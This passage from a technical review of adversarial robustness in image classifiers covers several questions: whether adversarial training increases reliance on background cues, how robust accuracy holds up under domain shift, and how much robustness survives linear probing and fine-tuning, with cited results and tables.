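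This may help explain why training with very small perturbation budgets gave the best transfer on most of Salman and colleagues' datasets. A slightly robust encoder could lose patterns peculiar to one network while keeping finer ones that are useful to many networks. Springer and colleagues propose this link, but most of the networks they compared had learned from ImageNet, so shared features may reflect that dataset as much as general usefulness. The important exception is CLIP, which never trained on ImageNet's labels.

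## Does adversarial training help or hurt when the same objects appear in a new domain?

Adversarial training favours patterns that survive small perturbations, but these patterns can still mislead a network when the same object appears somewhere else. For example, many photographs of cows show grass, and an attacker who can change each colour value by at most 4/255 can't turn a meadow into a beach. The meadow is therefore a robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't help a network recognise a cow on a beach.

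### How a new domain differs from a new task

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes between shifts that introduce new objects and shifts that show familiar objects in another context, such as a new background or a sketch. An engineer has to train a new head for new objects, and that head can learn to ignore unhelpful features. The old head usually stays in place for familiar objects, so if it learned to treat grass as evidence for "cow", nothing corrects that in the new domain. An encoder can therefore do well in linear probing on new classes and still fail on its original classes in unfamiliar surroundings.

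Several test sets keep ImageNet's classes and change the images. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes four of them. ImageNet-V2 is a second test set for the same classes, ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches per class, ImageNet-R contains non-photographic renditions, and ImageNet-A contains real photographs that standard networks tend to misclassify. Researchers call ImageNet-A a "natural adversarial" test set, but no attacker altered its images. Two further sets are ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur to ImageNet photographs, and ObjectNet, for which people photographed household objects in their own homes from varied angles.

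### Why adversarial training can favour background cues

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studies a linear model with two groups of features. *Core* features determine the answer $Y$. *Spurious* features, such as backgrounds, are correlated with the core features but give no further information about $Y$ once the core features are known. The model predicts $Y$ as $\langle X,\theta\rangle$, where $X$ is the input and $\theta$ the weights, and its loss is the squared error.

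The worst perturbation increases the size of each error by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, as in Deng and colleagues' linear model. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution, the average loss under attack is

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi},\quad c_2=1-c_1^2 .$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error without an attack. That error is lowest when all the weight is on the core features. The term $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ can be smaller when some of the weight moves to the background.

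In an invented example, a model uses one core feature and one background feature, which always have equal values in training. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give identical predictions on unaltered training images, but an attacker affects the two sets of predictions differently, as the table shows.

| Attacker's norm | $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, core feature only | $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, both features |
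|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 1 |

An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker has to divide the budget between the two features, so using both reduces the damage. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change both by the full $\varepsilon$, so the background gives no protection unless its feature is on a larger scale, which makes the same perturbation small compared with the background signal. For example, if the background feature's values are three times those of the core feature, weights of (0, 1/3) give the same predictions and reduce the $\ell_\infty$ attacker's effect to a third.

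Sharing the weight between the object and the background can hurt predictions in a new domain. If the background value there is the opposite of its training value, weights of (0.5, 0.5) predict zero for every image, while weights of (1, 0) still predict correctly.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they numerically solved a model with two core and three spurious features. Larger attack budgets shifted more of the weight to the spurious features under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, but under $\ell_\infty$ attacks this happened only after they increased the scale of those features. When they disrupted the correlations, a model that used all five features lost more accuracy than one restricted to the core features. Their formula is exact, but the condition on scale comes from these calculations and an informal argument, not a general theorem. The model also assumes that core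 and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which isn't true of an object's colour, for example.

### Tests on ImageNet networks

The researchers tested the prediction on photographs using 20 adversarially trained networks from Salman and colleagues. There was one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five $\ell_2$ budgets and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

The most direct evidence comes from images in which only the background changes. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet classes into nine categories and pastes objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from the object's own category or from a random one. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a network depends on a matching background. Nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget, and five of the ten trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, had a larger drop than the standard network.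 For ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, the drop was 18.9% of the accuracy on matching backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the standard version.

Waterbirds is a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water scenes. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear in their matching habitat. The researchers trained a new linear head on each frozen encoder, then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched scenes. All ten $\ell_2$ encoders and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ encoders had a larger accuracy gap between the two than the corresponding standard encoder. A new head therefore doesn't remove the problem if its training images contain the same misleading cue.

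Another test added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared how much accuracy fell. Networks trained with larger $\ell_2$ budgets were less sensitive to the object relative to the rest of the image. Networks trained with $\ell_\infty$ budgets showed this pattern on a ten-class dataset but not on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that background cues have a smaller scale when there are many similar classes, because a small change can then make a background match another class, but they did not measure that scale.

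ObjectNet provides weaker evidence. Adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, so the researchers divided each network's accuracy on the new images by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was roughly constant across networks on ImageNet-C, where corruption affects both object and background, but lower for robust networks on ObjectNet. They concluded that changed backgrounds explain the difference. However, ObjectNet also changes the objects' angle and rotation, and a less accurate network could have a lower ratio for other reasons.

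In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared vision transformers with the same architecture but different pretraining data. A network trained only on ImageNet scored 79.2% on ImageNet and 33.0% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 42%. One pretrained on two billion captioned images scored 85.5% and 51.1%, a ratio of 60%. On ImageNet-C, the two ratios were almost equal, at 71% and 74%. The pattern that Moayeri and colleagues attribute to adversarial training can therefore appear without it. The pasted backgrounds avoid most of this difficulty because the objects stay the same.

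Moayeri and colleagues also tinted CIFAR-10 images so that half the classes were usually redder and the other half usually greener. Networks trained on a stronger correlation between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept that correlation. This gain was up to four times the gain on unaltered images. The tint raised a whole colour channel by 0.25, or about 64 levels, far more than an attacker could undo with a budget of eight levels. The experiment used ordinary training, so it shows that a large, misleading cue can itself provide robustness.

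### When $\ell_\infty$ training can reduce dependence on backgrounds

In another test on wider ResNets, some $\ell_\infty$ networks depended less on backgrounds than the standard network. Moayeri and colleagues' theory explains why adversarial training might ignore a background cue, but not why it would reduce the dependence that ordinary training produces.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer a possible explanation in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. In their model, a core feature always matches the label, and a background feature matches it in a fraction $\zeta$ of the training images. They train a linear classifier, perturb the training data once to attack that classifier, then train a second classifier on the perturbed data. The background feature matches the label in half of the test images.

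A simplified example with invented numbers shows how training with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can help. Suppose the core feature points towards the correct class with an average strength of 1, while the background has a strength of 2 when it matches the class and −2 when it doesn't. If the background matches in 60% of images, its average strength is 0.4. A perturbation of 0.1 lowers both averages by the same amount, so the core feature loses 10% of its strength and the background loses 25%. Adversarial training can therefore make the classifier depend more on the core feature. If the background matches in 95% of images, its average strength is 1.8 and it loses less than 6%, so adversarial training can instead make the classifier depend more on the background.

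Wang, Pan and Wang find this pattern in their calculations and simulations. $\ell_\infty$ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test when the background correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, these perturbations helped only if the core feature separated the classes more easily than the background did. $\ell_2$ perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy. Simulations with ordinary adversarial training, which recomputes the attack at every step, gave similar results.

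The study refines Moayeri and colleagues' account but doesn't overturn it. It uses linear classifiers and artificial data, and nobody has measured how easily ImageNet classes can be told apart by background or by object. No image study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the pasted-background tests on newer robust encoders. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit, but for audio recordings.

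### Robust accuracy in a new domain

The tests so far used images that no attacker had altered, but a security team also needs to know whether robustness to attack survives the change of domain. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 706 models, 187 of them from published work. The benchmark covers 23 changes to the images: four alternative datasets each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 15 kinds of corruption. It also includes six attacks that differ from the one used in training.

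The researchers attacked images from each new domain with the same norm and budget used in the model's training. Average robust accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, by 20 for those trained at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, and by 27 for ImageNet models trained at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the drop was well above average in some domains, including fog (30 points) and artistic renditions (38 points).

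The table shows three CIFAR-10 models, with robust accuracy at 8/255. The figures for new domains weight the alternative datasets and the corruptions equally. BDM and FBF both use adversarial training. BDM is the most robust model in the source domain, and FBF is a faster method. CARD-Deck led a public ranking for accuracy on corrupted images.

| Model | Clean, source | Clean, new domains | Robust, source | Robust, new domains |
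|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| FBF | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

BDM keeps 82% of its clean accuracy in the new domains but only 63% of its robust accuracy. *OODRobustBench* stresses that models with higher robust accuracy lose more of it. This is true in percentage points, since BDM loses 26 and FBF loses 18. But BDM keeps a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy than FBF does, and it is still the more robust of the two in the new domains.

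Robust accuracy in the source domain is usually a good guide to robust accuracy in new domains. For most dataset changes and corruptions, a linear fit between the two explained more than 90% of the variation between models. The relation was weaker for fog, noise, contrast changes, ImageNet-A and artistic renditions of the CIFAR-10 classes. One method lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9, so a developer who expects noisy images should test on them directly. Clean accuracy had no clear relation to robust accuracy in new domains for CIFAR-10 models and only a weak one for ImageNet models.

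The researchers extended the fitted lines to estimate the robust accuracy that a model with a perfect score in the source domain would achieve in new domains. Their estimate for ImageNet was 43%. No existing model is close to perfect, so this estimate requires extrapolating far beyond the data. The slopes are more reliable. Each 10 extra points of robust accuracy in the source domain came with only about 1 extra point on ImageNet images with fog.

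Changing the attack can reduce robustness as much as changing the images. Robustness to attacks within one norm generally predicted robustness to other budgets and norms, but was almost unrelated to robustness against some attacks outside those norms, such as slight geometric distortions of an image.

### Large gains without protection from an attacker

The biggest recent improvements under natural shift have come from encoders built without adversarial training. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of encoders from Meta that learn from unlabelled images, the largest of which has 7 billion weights. Its method relies on larger models and carefully selected data, and it reports large gains on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

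Pretraining data can substantially affect accuracy in a new domain. Hwang and colleagues' ImageNet-only network scored 38.0% on ImageNet-R and 28.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, while their network pretrained on two billion captioned images scored 68.8% and 55.4%. After fine-tuning on a small dataset, however, networks with the largest pretraining sets often did worse in other domains than networks pretrained on less data.

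High accuracy under natural shift doesn't imply resistance to an attacker, because the two tests choose images differently. A natural test set measures average accuracy on images that somebody collected, while an attacker searches for a small change to each image that makes the model fail. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in an image, with weights of equal size. If every value changes by 4/255 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. If the attacker matches each direction to the sign of its weight, the effects all add up, and the score moves about $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$ times as far as it typically would at random. Ordinary images almost never contain such an aligned change, so a model can classify them well and still fail under attack. CARD-Deck, for example, has 83.5% clean accuracy and 0.5% robust accuracy in new domains.

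No adversarial evaluation of DINOv3 appears to have been published. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tests attacks on DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, mainly using a small version, on tasks that include classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Those results don't establish how DINOv3 would perform, although other self-supervised encoders without adversarial training have been easy to attack on new tasks. DINOv3's results on sketches and household objects should not count as evidence that it can resist attacks.

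### Textures, backgrounds and corruptions

Moayeri and colleagues' condition on scale may also explain why adversarial training helps with some changes of domain. An attacker can easily disrupt fine texture, but a background usually covers much of the image and is harder to disguise. This fits Utrera and colleagues' finding that a robust network recognised more of the repainted ImageNet photographs than a standard one. Adversarial training hurt when backgrounds changed, most clearly with $\ell_2$ budgets.

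Whether adversarial training helps on corrupted images depends on the comparison. *OODRobustBench* finds that robust CIFAR-10 models perform more predictably on corrupted images and attributes this to adversarial training, which raises accuracy on such images. In Moayeri and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C, adversarial training barely changed the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. Because robust networks have lower clean accuracy, an unchanged ratio still means more mistakes on corrupted images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that recent robust models have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy but not closed it.

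The effect of adversarial training is harder to judge for sketches and renderings. They usually lack natural texture, which should favour a robust network, but they may also lack the backgrounds that such a network has learned to use. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. That result covers several kinds of shift, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for sketches alone. A developer who expects sketches would need to test robust and standard versions of the same encoder on them, ideally at several perturbation budgets.

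## Does robustness survive ordinary adaptation to a new task?

Some robustness usually survives if the engineer freezes the robust encoder and trains only a linear head on unaltered images. Updating all the weights usually raises accuracy on such images but can remove nearly all the robustness. Later developers can avoid doing adversarial training themselves only if the robustness survives adaptation.

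### A limit on the damage to a linear head

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that the stability of an encoder's features limits how much an attack can increase the loss of a linear head. Let $f$ be the frozen encoder and $W$ the head, with one row of weights $W_k$ for each class. The encoder's *adversarial sensitivity score* on $n$ images is the average distance that the worst perturbation can move the features:

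$$s=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2 .$$

For the usual cross-entropy loss, averaged over the same images, the bound is

$$\text{adversarial loss}-\text{clean loss}\;\le\;2\,\max_k\|W_k\|_2\;s .$$

Because the head is linear, the score of class $k$ can change by at most the length of $W_k$ times the distance the features move. The factor of 2 covers the worst case for the loss, in which the correct class's score falls by the maximum amount while the other scores rise by the same amount. The theorem adds a term for sampling error to extend the result from these images to the whole data distribution. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this term is about 1.4% of the largest possible loss.

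In one experiment, Nern and colleagues trained a linear head for CIFAR-10 on an encoder that had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-100. The sensitivity score was 0.98 and the longest row of weights had length 4.4, so the bound on the increase in loss is $2\times4.4\times0.98\approx8.6$. The measured increase was 0.74, which roughly halves the probability the network assigns to the right label, whereas an increase of 8.6 would divide it by more than 5,000. The bound is loose because it assumes that the features always move in the direction that increases the loss most.

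The bound also suggests keeping the head's weights small. Adding a penalty on large weights shrank the longest row from 4.4 to 2.1 and reduced the increase in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because halving every weight in a linear head usually reduces the increase in loss without changing robust accuracy. The order of the class scores stays the same for every image, attacked or not.

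A second theorem avoids this problem by treating images individually. It uses the condition already given for linear heads, that the features must move too little to close the gap between the class scores. For the CIFAR-10 head, 13.4% of test images met this condition, and all of them withstood the attack. Robust accuracy was 42.2%, so the condition missed most of the images that withstood the attack. The condition also doesn't guarantee robustness in practice, because the researchers had to estimate the largest feature movement with an attack, and a better attack might find a larger one.

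The sensitivity score needs no labels, so an engineer can compute it on images from the target task before training anything. For a robust ImageNet encoder, the score was 1.27 on ImageNet itself, 2.75 on Intel Image (a set of scene photographs), 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images and 53.2 on enlarged Fashion-MNIST images. Linear heads kept most of their accuracy under attack on Intel Image, little on CIFAR-10 and none on Fashion-MNIST. Scores are comparable only within one encoder, because rescaling the features changes the score even when the head is rescaled to keep the predictions the same.

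### Stabilising the image before it reaches the encoder

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, derived a related bound from contrastive learning. Their adversarial contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ is small when an image and its attacked copy have features that point in nearly the same direction, away from those of other images. For features of length 1, the squared distance between two vectors is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so a small contrastive loss also means a small distance. The resulting bound is

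$$\text{adversarial loss}-\text{clean loss}\le M_C\sqrt{2-2\tau\big(\ln(M+1)-L_{\text{con}}\big)} .$$

Here $M_C$ is the most the classification loss can change per unit of feature movement, $M$ is the number of other images in the comparison, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the contrastive loss separates similar from dissimilar features. With invented values of $M_C=1$, $M=7$ and $\tau=0.5$, reducing the contrastive loss from 1.0 to 0.3 lowers the bound from 0.96 to 0.47.

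Liu and colleagues used this idea to protect a standard encoder without retraining it adversarially. They placed an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, in front of a large vision transformer. They trained the auto-encoder on target images to reconstruct them accurately while keeping the contrastive loss low under attack. They then trained a classifier on the reconstructed images in the ordinary way. This takes less computation than adversarially training the large encoder, but it requires adversarially training a smaller network for each target dataset.

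The theorem supports this arrangement less than it seems to. It bounds the damage in terms of the auto-encoder's compressed features, so $M_C$ has to cover everything after them, including the fragile vision transformer. If that transformer greatly magnifies small changes, $M_C$ is large and the bound is too loose to guarantee much robustness.

On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an attack on the whole pipeline, the preprocessor raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 1.19% to 40.31% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.56% to 79.31%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.05%, about 26 points higher than under PGD. AutoAttack should be the harder test, so a large difference in this direction suggests a fault in the evaluation. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was instead lower under AutoAttack (18.25%) than under PGD (56.59%). A plain auto-encoder, trained only to reconstruct images, reached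 18.48% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, so the contrastive loss brought no measurable benefit in that test. An attack designed for this defence could lower all these robust accuracies further.

### Retraining one layer or many

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, showed which layers a robust network's robustness depends on. They divided adversarially trained CIFAR networks into 17 blocks of layers. They reset some of the blocks, starting from the output end, and retrained them on unaltered images from the same dataset. They then attacked the retrained networks with 20-step PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 colour levels.

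The original CIFAR-10 network had 45.84% robust accuracy. Retraining only the final layers left it at about 46%, but as more blocks were retrained, it suddenly dropped to about 2% and then to zero. The CIFAR-100 network followed the same pattern, falling from about 25% to almost zero. Each network kept the same task and images throughout, so a change of dataset can't explain the loss.

The table compares linear heads trained for new tasks on frozen robust encoders with heads trained on frozen standard encoders. The perturbation budget is 8 colour levels for the CIFAR source datasets and 5 for ImageNet. Accuracies are percentages.

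| Source | Target | Clean, standard | Clean, robust | Under PGD, standard | Under PGD, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.05 | 72.05 | 0.00 | 17.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.66 | 41.59 | 0.00 | 11.63 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.49 | 88.33 | 0.01 | 22.66 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 72.84 | 68.88 | 0.05 | 15.21 |

A robust encoder gives some protection on tasks it was not trained on, unlike a standard encoder, which gives almost none. But adversarial training on the target task protects much better. A network trained adversarially on enlarged CIFAR-10 images reached 53.11% accuracy under the attack used in the third row, more than twice the frozen encoder's accuracy. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 82.00%.

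Shafahi and colleagues tested how much a change of classes matters by splitting CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes and training a robust encoder on one set. With the encoder frozen, a new head reached 25.16% robust accuracy on the same classes and 15.86% on the other 50. Both sets of photographs come from the same collection, so much of the drop probably comes from features that do not separate the new classes well. They averaged the two results and concluded that a frozen encoder matched the accuracy of adversarial training on all 100 classes. That comparison favours the frozen encoder, because choosing among 50 classes is easier than choosing among 100.

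Freezing the encoder helped most clearly when labelled images were very scarce. With only a few CIFAR-100 images per class, a linear head on the frozen ImageNet encoder had higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch or adversarial fine-tuning. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust.

### Why full fine-tuning can remove robustness

Adversarial training suppresses the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Ordinary fine-tuning may restore them, because they help predict the labels of unaltered images and the loss on those images includes no penalty for sensitivity to attack.

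When the encoder is frozen, an attack can move its features exactly as far as it could before adaptation. A new head can still combine those features in a fragile way, which is one reason robustness falls even in linear probing. But the head can't make the encoder respond to patterns it previously ignored. This restriction lowers clean accuracy, because some of those patterns would help with the target task.

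Nern and colleagues measured both effects under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In the table, each pair of percentages gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy. The sensitivity score is for the frozen encoder.

| Robust encoder's source | Target | Sensitivity score | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 |
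| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 |

As expected, fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 23 points and left almost no robustness. The encoder's sensitivity score rose from 0.98 to 8.93, meaning that attacks moved its features about nine times as far as before.

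The ImageNet encoder is an exception to the rule that freezing preserves robustness and fine-tuning destroys it. Its features were already unstable on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST before any adaptation, probably because the enlarged, blurry images differ so much from the photographs it was trained on. Freezing the encoder kept that instability, while fine-tuning it on Fashion-MNIST reduced the instability score from 53.2 to 9.0 and raised robust accuracy from zero to 63.5%. Training the head first and then the whole network raised robust accuracy further, to 73.9%. For the CIFAR-100 encoder, however, this two-stage method left only 1.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

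The Intel Image result is harder to explain. The frozen ImageNet encoder was already stable there, yet full fine-tuning kept all of its robustness. The encoder may have needed only small changes, since scene photographs resemble the images it was pretrained on and its clean accuracy was already above 91%. The experiment covered only two encoders and three targets, so differences in architecture or training could also explain the result. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high sensitivity score may mean fine-tuning is worth trying, but they found that the score did not predict robustness after fine-tuning.

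An engineer can also update all the weights while limiting how far the network drifts. Shafahi and colleagues did this with methods from lifelong learning, which aim to let a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one. They report that these methods raised the clean accuracy of a robust CIFAR-100 network by about 2% and preserved its robustness. Another option is to train only the linear head adversarially, but this requires adversarial images for the target task.

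### Robustness to noise, blur and weather

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, asked a similar question about image corruptions. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two versions made robust by adding altered images to the training data, one with DeepAug+AugMix and one with ANT. They measured the share of performance that each network lost under 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, none of which involved an attacker.

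With frozen encoders, the robust versions kept much of their advantage. In object detection on COCO, noise reduced the ordinary network's performance by 36% and the DeepAug+AugMix version's by 16%. The robust networks also kept an advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50 after full fine-tuning for detection and for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. But after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network lost the least accuracy.

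A Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, was the most robust model after full fine-tuning for detection and segmentation, despite having no special robustness training. Yamada and Otani argue that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. They compared only one transformer design and one convolutional design, so their results can't show which architectural features matter. In a separate test, smaller updates during fine-tuning reduced the share of performance lost to corruptions but also lowered performance on clean images.

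Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned four of Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The one trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 lost the least accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images but the largest share of its performance on the two target tasks. The researchers conclude that adversarial training does not help robustness transfer, but the result is more mixed. Networks trained with larger budgets lost a smaller share of their performance after fine-tuning, though they also started from lower clean performance, which makes the shares hard to compare. These tests don't show how much robustness to attack the networks kept.

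### What recent studies of standard encoders add

Two studies from 2025 followed vulnerability through adaptation in more detail, but with encoders that had no adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* tested seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders and one supervised encoder on ImageNet and other classification datasets. It used attacks tailored to each image and *universal* attacks, which apply the same perturbation to every image. The FGSM and PGD attacks had $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.25 and 1, presumably on a 0–255 colour scale.

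The study measured the percentage of its accuracy that each encoder lost under attack, then calculated the correlation between this drop on ImageNet and the average drop on the target tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation.

| Attack | Correlation, linear probing | Correlation, full fine-tuning | Average loss, linear probing | Average loss, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
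| Individual images | 0.88 | 0.36 | 60% | 49% |
| Universal | 0.94 | 0.93 | 49% | 43% |

With linear probing, an encoder's vulnerability on ImageNet predicted its vulnerability on other tasks well. This fits the theory, since both tasks use the same frozen features. Full fine-tuning weakened the relation for attacks on individual images but left it almost unchanged for universal attacks. Eight encoders are too few to estimate the weaker correlation precisely, but it is well below 0.93.

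Fine-tuning also reduced the average loss. This can be reconciled with Shafahi and colleagues' result because these encoders had not been adversarially trained, so they had no robustness from such training to lose. The averages also include weak attacks, such as one that changes a single pixel, so they overstate how well the networks would resist an attacker who picks the best method for each image.

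The more robust encoders mostly lost their advantage in other kinds of task. With frozen encoders, attacks reduced segmentation performance on the PASCAL VOC dataset by 73% to 78%, whichever encoder the system used. Segmentation and detection systems place large nonlinear networks on top of the encoder, but Nern and colleagues' bound covers only linear heads. A nonlinear head may greatly magnify a small change in the features.

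*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* measured robustness repeatedly during training. It fine-tuned one standard vision transformer into 231 models using seven methods, including linear probing, full fine-tuning and several methods that update only a small part of the network. The attack was 15-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255. For several methods on Caltech-256, clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy reached about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end.

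The early rise probably reflects a randomly initialised head learning to use the existing features. The later fall is consistent with further training adding fragile patterns to gain the last few points of clean accuracy. Stopping early would preserve some robustness, but even the peak is low at this budget. The decline was steeper on datasets with many similar classes, such as bird species, than on CIFAR-10.

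Linear probing gave one of the worst combinations of clean and robust accuracy in this study. This is consistent with the results for robust encoders, because a fragile encoder stays fragile when frozen. The best balance came from updating only the network's bias terms (the constants added within each layer) on CIFAR-10, and from training small modules inserted between layers on Caltech-256. The researchers leave adversarially trained encoders to future work, so it is unknown whether these methods would preserve existing robustness.

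A more recent evaluation adds little. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three standard ImageNet networks on four small-image datasets and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and random noise at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. ResNet-50 scored 92.44% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and between 23.20% and 49.39% under PGD. If the budget refers to colour values between 0 and 1, even 23.20% is too high, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then exceed 10% on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes. Either the attack was too weak or the budget used a different scale.

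### Weaknesses that pass from a public encoder to its users

Adaptation can also preserve a public encoder's weaknesses in the classifiers built on it. An attacker who downloads the encoder's weights can compute exactly the features that a linear head receives. Full fine-tuning changes those features, but the high correlation for universal attacks suggests that some weaknesses remain.

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much attacks improve when the attacker knows more about how a classifier was built. It made about 20,000 comparisons using 352 classifiers, which were built on 21 families of public encoders and covered four datasets and four ways of fine-tuning. Attacks based only on knowing which public encoder a classifier used often did better than a strong method that queries the classifier many times,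 and nearly as well as an attack with full access. Keeping the head and the fine-tuning data secret therefore gives limited protection when the attacker knows which public encoder was used.

The tested encoders were mostly older convolutional networks trained by self-supervision, with two small vision transformers. Arakelyan and colleagues also cite earlier work that found it almost impossible to predict whether a particular adversarial image would fool a model the attacker can't inspect. But a high average success rate across many images is still a serious problem for a developer if an attacker can make repeated attempts on the system.

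## Must pretraining be robust, or can robustness be added on the new task?

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of a robust encoder's robustness, so a developer who needs protection may have to do adversarial training on the target task anyway. Starting from a publicly available standard encoder would then take less compute than robust pretraining. Researchers disagree about how much robustness is lost by skipping robust pretraining. Their experiments use robust fine-tuning, mostly with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 4/255 or 8/255.

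### Three starting points for the same training

In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for robust pretraining. They fine-tuned all the weights of a ResNet-50 with adversarial training at 8/255, starting from random weights, a standard ImageNet encoder, or an encoder that Salman and colleagues had trained adversarially at 4/255. Each pair of percentages gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255.

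| Target | Random weights | Standard encoder | Robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 49.0 / 31.8 | 64.7 / 39.9 | 75.9 / 48.4 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 12.4 / 3.7 | 53.3 / 19.7 | 65.7 / 26.6 |
| Stanford Dogs | 7.3 / 3.6 | 42.0 / 13.3 | 60.1 / 19.8 |

The robust encoder did best in every comparison, but Liu and colleagues overstate the results when they call robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness". The standard encoder reached between 67% and 82% of the robust encoder's accuracy under attack, and on birds it was five times as accurate under attack as a network trained from random weights.

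Pretraining with a larger perturbation budget did not always make the fine-tuned model more robust. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, after ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, accuracy under AutoAttack was 24.76% for an encoder pretrained with a budget of 1/255, 23.47% for 4/255 and 27.71% for 8/255.

### TWINS: keeping the statistics of pretraining

Liu and colleagues first tried two simpler ways to preserve an encoder's robustness during robust fine-tuning. One penalised changes to the pretrained features, and the other mixed attacked ImageNet images into the training data. Neither raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or Caltech-256, perhaps because both restrict the network so tightly that it learns the new task badly.

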